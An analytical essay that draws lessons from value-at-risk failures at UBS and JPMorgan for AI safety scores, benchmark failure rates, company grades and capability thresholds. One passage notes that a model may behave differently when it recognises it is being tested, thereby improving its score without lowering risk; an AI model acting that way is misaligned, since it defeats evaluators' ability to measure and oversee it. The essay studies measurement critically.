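# Lessons from value-at-risk for single-number risk metrics of AI systems

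## Value-at-risk and the AI measures compared with it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that an investment portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Large financial firms began using VaR in the late 1980s, and bank supervisors built capital rules on it in 1996. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, critics have made four main complaints: banks calibrated VaR on data from calm markets, it left out how large the worst losses could be, banks computed it themselves and could push it down, and executives and supervisors took comfort from it.

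AI companies and the organisations that test their systems now also publish summary measures. Examples include a chatbot's failure rate on a set of test questions, a company's letter grade for safety, and whether a new model reaches some level of dangerous ability. Developers rely partly on such measures when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. Whether these measures can fail as VaR did depends first on what each one measures.

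### What VaR measures and what it omits

Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, an early introduction to VaR, imagine a manager whose boss has read about other companies' losses on derivatives and wants to know whether the same could happen to their company. A list of the company's positions would help only if there were a handful of them. Separate risk figures for each position wouldn't help either, because a loss on one currency may cancel a gain on another. VaR accounts for these offsets and summarizes the risk of the whole portfolio as one amount of money. The user picks a probability of x percent and a holding period of t days, and the VaR is the loss that the portfolio should have only an x percent chance of exceeding over the next t days. The figure is meaningless without both x and t. (Bankers often quote the complement of x, so x = 5 gives a "95% VaR".) Theory gives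 little guidance on choosing x. J.P. Morgan used 5 percent in RiskMetrics, the system that did much to spread VaR after 1994, while the oil company Mobil used 0.3 percent in its 1997 annual report.

Statisticians call a cut-off of this sort a quantile. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, write it for any distribution of losses as

Q(β) = inf{ℓ : F(ℓ) ≥ β},

where F(ℓ) is the share of outcomes with a loss of ℓ or less. In words: line up the outcomes from the smallest loss to the largest, and walk along the line until a share β of them is behind you. The loss at which you stop is the VaR at level β.

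Linsmeier and Pearson compute the VaR of a single contract. On 20 May 1996, an American company holds an agreement to pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days. The agreement's value depends on three market rates: the dollar–pound exchange rate, the three-month dollar interest rate and the three-month pound interest rate. Linsmeier and Pearson take the percentage change in each rate on each of the last 100 business days and apply each day's changes to the rates of 20 May. This gives 100 hypothetical one-day profits and losses, ranging from a profit of $212,050 to a loss of $143,207. The fifth-worst result, a loss of $97,230, is the one-day 95% VaR.

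This method is called historical simulation. A second method assumes that market rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The contract's daily gains and losses then have a standard deviation of about $52,500. Since 5 percent of outcomes in a normal distribution lie more than 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, the VaR is 1.65 × $52,500, or about $86,600. This is 11 percent lower than the first result for the same contract on the same day, though both calculations are correct. A third method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws thousands of hypothetical days from whatever distribution the user thinks reasonable. Anyone who computes a VaR therefore has some choice over the result.

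In the ordered list of 100 results, four losses are worse than $97,230, and their size has no effect on the VaR. If the worst had been $143 million instead of $143,207, the VaR would still be $97,230.

VaR can hide differences in severity, meaning how much harm a failure does as distinct from how often it happens. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios for tomorrow, and two portfolios whose largest loss in 990 of them is $10 million. In the other ten scenarios, the first portfolio loses $12 million and the second loses $1 billion. Ranked from smallest to largest, the 990th loss is $10 million for both portfolios, so both have a 99% VaR of $10 million. But a bank with $100 million in capital would survive every scenario with the first portfolio and have a 1% chance of ruin with the second. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, differs between them. For the worst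 1% of scenarios, it is $12 million for the first portfolio and $1 billion for the second.

Counting the days on which losses exceed VaR doesn't reliably separate the two portfolios either. Over a year of 250 trading days, each should lose more than its VaR on two or three days, so a supervisor who counts those days but ignores the size of the losses will get much the same count for both.

### How the figure entered regulation

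Supervisors chose to count those days. The Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors and central banks from the main industrial countries, decided in 1996 that banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors suffer any. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the banks had asked for this as an alternative to a standard formula that the Committee proposed in 1993.

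A bank that took up the offer had to compute its VaR every day, at 99%, for a holding period of ten days, from at least one year of past data. Its capital charge was the higher of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR;
- three times the average daily VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

The second amount normally applies, since the first exceeds it only when VaR jumps above three times its recent average.

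Some banks protested that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee replied that extreme price moves can be more common than a bell curve implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. The multiplier of three was an allowance for these weaknesses, but a blunt one, because tripling value-at-risk does not add the losses it omits. If the rule is applied to the two portfolios above, ignoring the holding period, the bank holds 30 against each, which is more than enough for a loss of 12 but far too little for a loss of 1,000.

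Each bank's own model now set its capital requirement. The Committee addressed this awkward arrangement with backtesting, which means checking a risk figure against what later happened. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors compare a bank's one-day VaR with its trading result on each of the last 250 or so trading days. They use one-day VaR because a trading portfolio changes too much over ten days for a ten-day comparison to be meaningful. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. A correct 99% model should produce two or three exceptions a year, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions.

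| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

A bank with an average ten-day VaR of $100 million holds $300 million in capital in the green zone, $365 million after seven exceptions and $400 million after ten. In the yellow zone, the higher multiplier applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, barring an extraordinary upheaval in the markets. The Committee wanted a middle zone because 250 days are too few to tell good models from bad ones with any confidence.

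The same document notes that a loss far beyond the VaR should worry a supervisor more than a loss slightly beyond it, and a supervisor could weigh this when deciding on a yellow-zone penalty. The zones, however, depend only on the number of exceptions. Later rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, keep the same bands of exceptions but rename the yellow zone amber and use a different scale of multipliers.

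### The AI measures

The failure rate on a safety benchmark is the AI measure that most resembles VaR. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that testers use to score how safely an AI model behaves, and the failure rate is the share of these on which the model behaves unacceptably. The AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons runs one for chatbots called AILuminate. It has 24,000 prompts per language, covering twelve categories of hazard. Half of the prompts are public for practice, and half are private for the official test. A set of other AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

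The resulting figure is a percentage close to zero or a hundred, so "99.5% safe" is easily misread as a 99.5% VaR. To measure a failure rate, the tester sets a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses and counts how often the model crosses it. VaR is nearly the reverse, because the user sets the probability in advance and calculates a loss. The failure rate more closely resembles a bank's count of VaR exceptions.

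A failure rate can be converted to a VaR by assigning a loss of 0 to each acceptable response and a loss of 1 to each unacceptable one. The 99% VaR is the 99% quantile of these losses, which is 0 if the model fails on 1 percent of prompts or fewer and 1 if it fails on more. It can take no other value because pass/fail results don't include the size of each loss.

A real VaR for a language model needs a graded loss for every response, and Zollo and colleagues show how to work with one. In their example, an organisation wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. Like a bank's VaR, this is a statement about a quantile. The basic guarantee holds only if the test queries are a random sample of those the chatbot will receive in use, although the same work offers an extension for some cases in which they differ. The scores also usually run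 from 0 to 1, so the worst possible response gets a 1, whereas a trading loss has no such ceiling. The safety measures that developers and evaluators commonly publish are not statements about quantiles.

Grades are a step further from the raw results. MLCommons turns AILuminate failure rates into five grades, four of which compare a system with a reference. A system is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" if it gives between one and a half and three times as many, "Good" between half and one and a half times, and "Very Good" less than half. If the reference fails on 2 percent of prompts, a "Good" system fails on between 1 and 3 percent. "Excellent" requires a failure rate under 0.1 percent, whatever the reference's rate. The notes to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* say a good grade indicates that a system's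 risk is as low as the reference's or lower within the scope of the test, "not that it is risk free".

Other grades describe companies, such as those in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The index covers nine AI developers and 37 indicators, including benchmark results, whistleblowing policies, military work and the quality of a company's plans for systems more capable than people. Seven experts read the evidence and grade each company in six domains, using whatever weights they think right, and the Institute averages the grades. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic came top with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI on 2.28 and Google DeepMind on 2.01. These scores summarise the experts' opinions of how a company behaves, and readers cannot derive a probability or amount of harm from them.

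A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so. This means, roughly, that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was being rewritten.

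Anthropic (2023) has a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. One of its thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first version paired capability levels with required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. It adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Supervisors did something similar in 1996, when they adopted value-at-risk, which banks had built for themselves.

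A capability threshold also works somewhat like the Basle zones, because crossing it triggers a response. But it depends only on whether a system has a given ability, not on how likely anyone is to use that ability for harm or how much harm would follow. A risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm, would be much closer to VaR.

None of the AI measures is a quantile of losses, and an objection to VaR does not apply to them just because they are also short and convenient. We need to check for each of the four failures separately.

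### Four questions to put to a case

The failures are easier to look for when they are written as yes-or-no questions. For a single case, the answer may be yes to several questions or to none.

*Did the data behind the measure come from calmer conditions than those in which the harm arose?* In its 1996 overview, the Basle Committee warned that a short run of past data could give a very low measure of risk if it coincided with a long quiet spell. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks. A correct 99% model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. Calm data doesn't account for all of that change, since Begley and colleagues attribute some of the exceptions to deliberate under-reporting. For an AI model,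 calm conditions are test prompts that are milder, shorter or less persistent than what users later type. The answer is yes only if the test lacked the conditions that mattered, not merely because it was finite.

The two portfolios test whether VaR would have stayed the same if the worst failures had been far worse. One can often answer this question for a measure from its definition alone, before anything has gone wrong.

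*Did a party under measurement improve the result without reducing the risk?* A bank that lowers its VaR by selling dangerous holdings has done what the rule intended. Begley and colleagues describe why a bank might under-report its risk instead. It saves capital today and faces a higher multiplier later only if markets move enough to expose it. This trade-off is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital, which is also the bank whose true risk a supervisor most needs to know. In AI, the party under measurement may be the developer. It may also be the model, which, unlike a trading portfolio, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness).

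*Did executives or supervisors rely on the measure instead of a closer look they could have taken?* Somebody with the power to act must have relied on it despite having better evidence or being able to get it. A good measure followed by a bad outcome isn't enough. Linsmeier and Pearson described this risk, though they didn't quite call it one. They wrote that traders and front-line risk managers would treat VaR as one tool among many, alongside stress tests, which estimate losses under a specified severe scenario. They expected VaR to be used alone only in oversight by senior management, and even there they thought other information would often accompany it.

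## UBS in 2007: holdings that the risk figure left out

In 2007 and the first half of 2008, the Swiss bank UBS took about $42.8 billion of write-downs (cuts in the recorded value of its assets), mostly on securities tied to American home loans. UBS held about $50 billion of one kind of security, which accounted for about $21.7 billion of the write-downs. These holdings had almost no effect on the bank's value-at-risk.

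UBS investigated what happened and published a summary, its Shareholder Report, in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the full version with help from outside law firms and accountants. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank's supervisor, then made its own inquiries, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's conclusions. The Commission started from the bank's work, so the two accounts aren't independent. It also had a stake of its own, and conceded that supervisors too had missed the danger.

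### What UBS held

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. Banks pooled these loans and sold securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools such securities and divides the claims on them into ranked layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first. The top tranche, called super senior, loses money only after all the tranches below it have been wiped out, and rating agencies gave it their highest grade, AAA.

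In a $100 million CDO whose lower tranches absorb the first $40 million of losses, the super senior holder loses nothing if the pool loses $1 million or $39 million, but loses $20 million if the pool loses $60 million. A long run of small losses in the pool therefore doesn't affect the holder's results, which look the same as those of a safe asset. The finance professor Philippe Jorion made much the same point in his lecture *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009), where he compared owning these tranches to selling insurance against a large fall in prices. While American house prices rose, the tranches were safe and their prices hardly moved.

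Because super senior tranches seemed so safe, they paid very little interest and were hard to sell. UBS's CDO desk, which put CDOs together for investors, kept these tranches as a long-term investment and bought more from third parties. Those purchases made up $20.8 billion of the $50 billion, according to passages of the Shareholder Report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. UBS could borrow cheaply and passed that low rate on to all its trading desks, so even a low-interest security earned a little more than it cost to fund. The margin was so thin that the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale.

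### How $50 billion came to count as almost nothing

A bank with millions of positions has no useful price history for many of them. It therefore treats each one as if it moved with some market rate that does have a history, a step called mapping. Jorion, citing the Shareholder Report, says UBS mapped its AAA tranches to the yields of ordinary AAA corporate bonds. But a AAA rating means something different for a CDO than for a company. In a falling market, the tranches that protect a super senior holder can disappear suddenly, and the history of corporate bond yields doesn't show this.

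The rating was therefore part of the calculation before anyone computed a VaR. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, staff gave too much weight to the AAA rating, the risk measures reflected this, and the bank came to regard the holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added little to the total. Key internal reports then omitted them.

Hedging also kept super senior positions out of the figures that senior management saw. For the largest group of these positions, the desk bought protection on a small part of each, typically 2 to 4 percent, and considered the position fully hedged. The reports to senior management gave net figures, in which a fully hedged position counts as zero. On a $1 billion holding, such protection covers the first $20 million to $40 million of losses. UBS wrote down its super senior holdings by about 43 percent of their face value. On $1 billion, that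 would be a loss of $430 million, of which the bank would bear at least $390 million. At the end of 2007, these partly protected positions accounted for about 63 percent of the super senior losses.

The desk chose 2 to 4 percent after a statistical analysis of past price movements. The risk models and the hedge that justified leaving the holdings out of the reports were therefore both based on the same calm period in prices.

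Required capital was based on VaR, so the multiplier of three in the 1996 rules added nothing for holdings that the VaR figure left out. The Commission found that the positions needed only a small amount of capital because of their rating, and that this was in line with international practice.

A cruder control, such as a limit on the face value of the holdings, might have worked better because it would have applied regardless of their rating. Most of the business lines had no such limit.

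### Why five good years gave a low figure

UBS's VaR and its stress tests used five years of data. Risk.net's article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, in its account of the Shareholder Report, quotes a description of this period as one of "relatively positive growth". Five years contain about 1,250 trading days. If a bank uses historical simulation, which applies each past day's market changes to today's portfolio, its 99% VaR is roughly the thirteenth-worst of the 1,250 results. If the sample includes no days from a housing slump, that result only shows the loss from a bad day in a good market.

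Banks that estimate volatility instead have a similar problem. Volatility here is the standard deviation of daily returns, and the simplest estimate weights all past days equally:

σ = √[(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / n],

where each r is one day's percentage return and n is the number of days. Jorion gives 0.7 percent a day as the average for American shares in 2004–2006, which was unusually low. Suppose that volatility then jumps to 2 percent and stays there for a month of 20 trading days. An estimate from the last 250 days rises only to about 0.88 percent, and one from the last 1,250 days to about 0.74 percent, because the calm days swamp the new ones. Under a bell curve the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility. The bank with the five-year sample would report a VaR of 1.7 percent of the portfolio's value when the right answer was 4.7 percent.

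This explains why VaR figures in general were low in early 2007 and slow to rise. It explains less about the super senior tranches, because UBS's data were not only calm but also measured corporate bond yields rather than the tranches themselves. More years of data would have added some bad days for corporate bonds, but no crash in the tranches, which had never had one.

Backtesting gave no warning while the holdings grew. Jorion compiled the number of VaR exceptions at three commercial banks that reported VaR at the 99% level, where two or three exceptions a year would be normal.

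| Bank | 2006 | First half of 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 0 | 0 | 16 | 13 |
| Credit Suisse | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

UBS went eighteen months without an exception. If its model had been right and the days independent, the chance of that would have been about 2 percent (0.99 to the power of 375). Anyone who took the test at face value would have concluded that UBS's VaR was too high. UBS then had 29 exceptions in six months, when ten in a year are enough for the red zone. Jorion concludes that the system was flawed and that bad luck can't account for the exceptions. Backtesting detected the flaw only after the losses had begun.

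### What senior managers relied on

The Commission found that internal reports to senior management stayed optimistic until the middle of 2007, citing the hedges, the AAA ratings and the supposed ease of selling the securities. The CDO desk was convinced that it could sell about $50 billion of them at short notice. It added to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, and managers in the fixed-income business considered requesting higher risk limits to make room for more. According to Risk.net's summary of the Shareholder Report, the CDO and mortgage teams did request higher limits. A planning paper from the end of May forecast considerable growth in securitization, which would require much higher VaR limits. By the Commission's account, UBS did not grasp the size and nature of its exposure until early August.

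The charge of false comfort has some support, because UBS had better evidence available. Its own research analysts were publishing pessimistic material on subprime loans, including an investor presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". Some competitors had begun to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. After losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund inside UBS, the bank's internal auditors told a group risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could lose their protection abruptly.

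Still, the warnings were weaker than they look now. The analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to lose value, so they gave no warning about the securities UBS held. The risk committee responded to the auditors by asking for a closer examination of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had broken out. It is harder to excuse senior managers' lack of a concise overview of the bank's total subprime holdings, because adding up the holdings required no forecast or model.

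### How much of the blame belongs to VaR

In early 2008, UBS removed its American mortgage exposures from its daily VaR calculation. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, another Risk.net article, quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was neither "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them. This explanation is true enough, but it is also convenient for the bank because it puts the blame on a statistic.

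The Commission wrote that no single factor could explain the write-downs, which it attributed to a combination of weaknesses. UBS set ambitious growth targets for its investment bank, gave its traders cheap funding and put no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007. Staff sometimes sought approval for a hedge only after the bank had acquired the securities, which left the approvers little choice. About half of the write-downs came from outside the super senior portfolio.

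The Group Executive Board managed risk mainly through stress testing, which is supposed to make up for what VaR leaves out. At UBS the scenarios drew on historical statistics, staff discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the real shocks were far larger than any the bank had tested. The stress tests and the VaR models shared the same optimistic inputs, so neither could correct the other. Expected shortfall would not have fixed this, because if the model gives a holding almost no loss in any scenario, the average loss across the worst scenarios is also almost nothing.

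UBS's models didn't contain the loss, so UBS is a poor example of VaR's failure to measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off, although people often cite the crisis as one. The two portfolios compared earlier do show that failure. The model contained the billion-dollar loss, but VaR excluded it because it lay beyond the cut-off.

It isn't clear that anyone at UBS gamed the risk figure. The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions seem to have trusted the controls. Yet a little protection took whole positions off the reports while leaving nearly all of the risk in place, which is what a manipulator would have wanted. A risk measure can therefore improve without the risk falling, even if nobody intends it. The pay scheme didn't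 discourage this either. UBS admitted in its Shareholder Report, according to Lanka Business Online, that pay gave staff "insufficient incentives" to protect the bank in the long term.

The defence that everyone made the same mistake is only partly right. The Commission said that virtually all other market players had misjudged these securities, but Jorion found wide differences between banks in 2007. Those that did better tended to value the securities themselves instead of relying on ratings. He also retells an account in which Goldman Sachs noticed in December 2006 that its mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR several days running, investigated, and cut its exposure. VaR was useful there because the losses showed up in the daily results compared with it, and because the bank looked into the cause.

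UBS's troubles continued after the mortgage write-downs of early 2008. Its write-downs on credit assets reached $50.6 billion before the Swiss National Bank promised it $60 billion in aid that October, according to Campbell's *Never again*.

No VaR formula could have restored holdings that an earlier judgment had set to zero. AI scores also depend on earlier judgments. A chatbot's failure rate cannot reflect harms outside AILuminate's hazard categories, or dangerous answers that the judging models mistakenly accept. UBS could have found its missing risk by adding up the face value of what it owned, but an AI developer has no such total to check against. For each score, one therefore has to ask which hazards count as zero because of an earlier assumption.

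## JPMorgan in 2012 and other banks: lowering the figure, not the risk

Several people at JPMorgan Chase set out to lower the risk figure, which nobody at UBS seems to have done. In January 2012 one of JPMorgan's units exceeded its VaR limit, and the bank responded by changing how the unit calculated VaR. The portfolio responsible for the breach then tripled in size and lost more than $6.2 billion.

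The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the trades, nicknamed "whale" trades for their enormous size, and published a 300-page staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, then used the findings in a letter urging bank regulators to tighten their capital rules, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012). The year in the letter's heading is wrong, since Levin describes a hearing held in March 2013. He was arguing for a policy, but much of his evidence comes from the bank's own emails and presentations.

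### Why the unit wanted a lower figure

The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on companies' creditworthiness.

Late in 2011, senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets. This total, which weights each holding by its estimated risk, determines how much capital a bank must have. VaR is one of the inputs. The obvious way to reduce the total was to sell some of the portfolio, but the traders estimated that this would cost $400 million to $516 million. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, asked them whether they could avoid a "fire sale".

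In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the CIO's credit and equity trading, sent Drew a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion through changes to three risk models and by another $2 billion through changes to the portfolio. More than three-quarters of the reduction would therefore come without any change in what the bank held.

In the early summer of 2011, Martin-Artajo asked the unit's senior quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new VaR models that would give lower results. In October he asked for a related model to calculate the 95% VaR, which the bank published and used in day-to-day risk management. Hagan told the subcommittee that he was under pressure to work quickly and finished the model in two months.

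Meanwhile, the traders tried to lower the portfolio's risk-weighted assets by buying positions that would offset its existing bets. Instead, the portfolio became larger, more complicated and riskier.

### The argument from a year without exceptions

CIO staff thought the old VaR was too high because, by Hagan's account, losses should have exceeded it on at least five days in a hundred but had not done so once in the previous year.

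Statistically, this is a strong argument. A correct 95% VaR should produce about 12 exceptions in 250 trading days. If the days are independent, the chance of having none is 0.95^250, or about three in a million. The old model almost certainly overstated the risk of the portfolio the bank held that year.

However, a year without exceptions doesn't show how large the overstatement was. The count would be zero whether the worst daily loss was 95 percent of VaR or 10 percent. To work out how far to cut the figure, the staff would have needed to look at the size of the daily losses. The record also described the old portfolio, while the limit had to control the one the traders were building. UBS, too, had a long run without exceptions just before its losses began.

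### A new model, and a larger portfolio

In January 2012 the CIO exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank on four consecutive days. CIO staff hurried Hagan's model through approval instead of reducing the portfolio, explaining that the model should cut the portfolio's VaR by 44 percent. The bank's Model Review Group, which checks risk models before the bank uses them, approved it while questions remained about how it worked and how staff would run it. On its first day, the model cut the portfolio's VaR by 50 percent and brought the CIO and the bank well within their limits.

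If a new model halves the VaR of every position, traders can hold twice as much under the same limit. Doubling the limit would have the same effect, but asking for that would plainly be asking to take more risk, while a new model could pass as a technical improvement.

The portfolio's notional size (the face value of its contracts) grew from about $51 billion to about $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. A portfolio of that size would have exceeded both limits under the old model, but it never exceeded them under the new one. Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, but the existing positions kept losing money, and by December the loss had passed $6.2 billion. Levin's letter describes credit markets at the time as relatively benign, so a crisis missing from the data does not explain the loss.

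In May, the bank went back to the old model, which nearly doubled the CIO's VaR. The bank later admitted that staff had entered trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and that mistakes in the data and the formulas had made the VaR too low. Some of the fall in January may therefore have been accidental. But an error that raised the VaR would probably have been found sooner, because the people who had ordered the model wanted a low figure and would have asked why it was high.

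JPMorgan gave investors the new VaR figures without telling them that the model had changed. It did not submit the model to its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), because it didn't plan to use that version for regulatory purposes. The OCC failed to notice the change. When it later examined the bank's models, it found 40 in use that the Model Review Group had rejected.

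JPMorgan said it had developed the model to comply with new Basel rules, and its internal task force reported that staff had thought the model more accurate. Levin calls the episode manipulation. The staff may well have believed that the old figure was too high, but this doesn't change the answer to the question about gaming, because the VaR halved overnight without a matching fall in risk.

Their sincerity does matter for the remedy, since a rule against dishonest models won't stop people who believe in theirs. Levin proposes that before a bank uses an unconventional technique, it should have to show that the technique is at least as accurate as the one it replaces. The subcommittee later charted the results of both VaR models over the same period and found the old one much more accurate. An AI developer that replaces a safety test could similarly run the old and new tests on the same model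 and publish both results.

### The other warnings

VaR worked at JPMorgan until the bank changed the model. Like Goldman Sachs in 2006, JPMorgan had a timely warning, and it also had warnings from sources other than VaR.

The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets, at 99% confidence. At the end of February 2012 it was $6.3 billion for the CIO, up more than 300 percent in under seven weeks. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager at the CIO, called the result "garbage". The head of the research group that produced it defended it, pointing out that the CIO had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in those weeks. The CIO could still have avoided the large trades of late March, but Martin-Artajo instead proposed lowering the figure without reducing the risk, as the unit had already done with VaR.

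Weiland later testified that the $6.3 billion figure had turned out to be accurate. That overstates the model's accuracy, because a 99% figure is a level that losses should rarely exceed, not a forecast of what the portfolio will lose. Losing almost exactly that amount at once, in calm markets, suggests, if anything, that the figure was too low. It was still far more useful than the CIO's own estimates that the trades could lose at most $200 million to $500 million.

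The portfolio also exceeded all five kinds of risk limit and warning level that applied to it. The CIO recorded six breaches in the last quarter of 2011, 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and 160 in April alone. The portfolio breached one limit, on losses from a rise in the cost of insuring against default, for 71 trading days in a row, and by the end was over it by more than 1,000 percent. When a colleague told Drew about a breach of this limit, she replied that she had no memory of the limit and that it was "old and outdated".

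The charge that VaR gave managers false comfort only partly fits this case. The new VaR did make JPMorgan's portfolio look acceptable, and managers had better evidence that they could have used. But they also had several alarming numbers, so a single reassuring one did not hide the danger from them. They explained each alarming number away, usually by saying that the measure was too strict.

In March 2012 Hagan suggested another way to reduce required capital. The rules applied one formula to derivatives in the CIO's "tranche book" and another to those in its "index book". He proposed dividing the positions between the two books in whatever way gave the lowest total, and wrote that the split should be "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations". Several colleagues told him off for putting this in an email, but others helped him work out the split. The bank eventually let the CIO choose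 the most favourable initial split, as long as each position then stayed in its book.

Hagan denied that this was an abuse of the rules. He thought they contained too many "arbitrary factors of three" for the resulting capital to reflect the bank's real risks. The 1996 multiplier was indeed crude. But once staff see a formula as arbitrary, they can treat lowering its result as a puzzle unrelated to safety.

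### Whether banks short of capital under-report

JPMorgan is only one bank, and it was investigated because it lost so much. To test whether banks generally under-report risk, Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The rate of exceptions was very low before the crisis, very high during it, and low again in 2010–2013, at 0.15 per quarter. The average over the whole sample was 0.54, close to the 0.63 that a correct 99% VaR should produce, even though the rates in the separate periods were not.

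Markets changed faster than the models did in 2007–2009, which could explain the high rate of exceptions without deliberate under-reporting. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had exceptions, and when. If banks under-report risk to lower their capital requirements, they should have more exceptions after their equity (shareholders' capital) has fallen.

Counting exceptions avoids a difficulty that a study of VaR itself would have. A bank that is short of equity may take more risk or less, and an honest bank's VaR will rise or fall accordingly. Its losses should still exceed its VaR on one day in a hundred. In simplified form, the study estimates

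exceptions(i, t+1) = β × equity(i, t) + λ(i) + δ(t) + other factors + error,

where i is the bank and t is the quarter. The term λ(i) removes lasting differences between banks, such as better or worse modelling skill, and δ(t) removes shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. What remains is whether a bank has unusually many exceptions when its equity is unusually low. The estimate of β is −0.63, with both quantities measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation of exceptions is 1.86, so when equity falls by one standard deviation, the bank has 0.63 × 1.86, or about 1.17, more exceptions in the next quarter. That is more than twice the average. Begley and colleagues estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that the bank's reported VaR would be about 20 percent too low.

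One innocent explanation remains, which is that a bank unprepared for the crisis might have lost equity and had a failing model at the same time. To address this, the study compares banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. The exception that moves a bank into the yellow zone raises its capital multiplier by 0.40. Each further exception in that zone adds only 0.10 or 0.15, and the bank is by then already under closer scrutiny. A bank just above the boundary therefore has less to lose from another exception than a bank just below it, but there is no obvious reason for their models to differ sharply in quality.

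Supervisors assign zones on a full year's results, so Begley and colleagues counted each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters and allowed for about one more. A bank with three or fewer could expect to end the year in the green zone, and a bank with four to eight could expect to end it in the yellow. Banks with four to seven exceptions averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, almost five times the average of 0.50 for banks with two or three.

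The gap is large, but the study has only 24 observations on the yellow side, even before it narrows the range. Also, a bank that has just had six exceptions probably has a worse model than a bank that has had two. The better evidence is that low equity predicts future exceptions more strongly above the boundary than below it (p = 0.06), and that this pattern does not appear at an arbitrary boundary.

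Most of the effect comes from the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with about 4.35 additional exceptions, compared with about one at other times. When Begley and colleagues exclude mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and keep the controls for bank and quarter, the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study is good evidence that banks under-report risk when capital is scarce and markets are in trouble, but not that they do so all the time.

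### Banks that reported too much risk

In calm years, banks more often overstated their VaR. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. A correct 99% VaR should have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had only two. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79 percent. They attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks added up the VaRs of different businesses, which made too little allowance for gains in one business offsetting losses in another.

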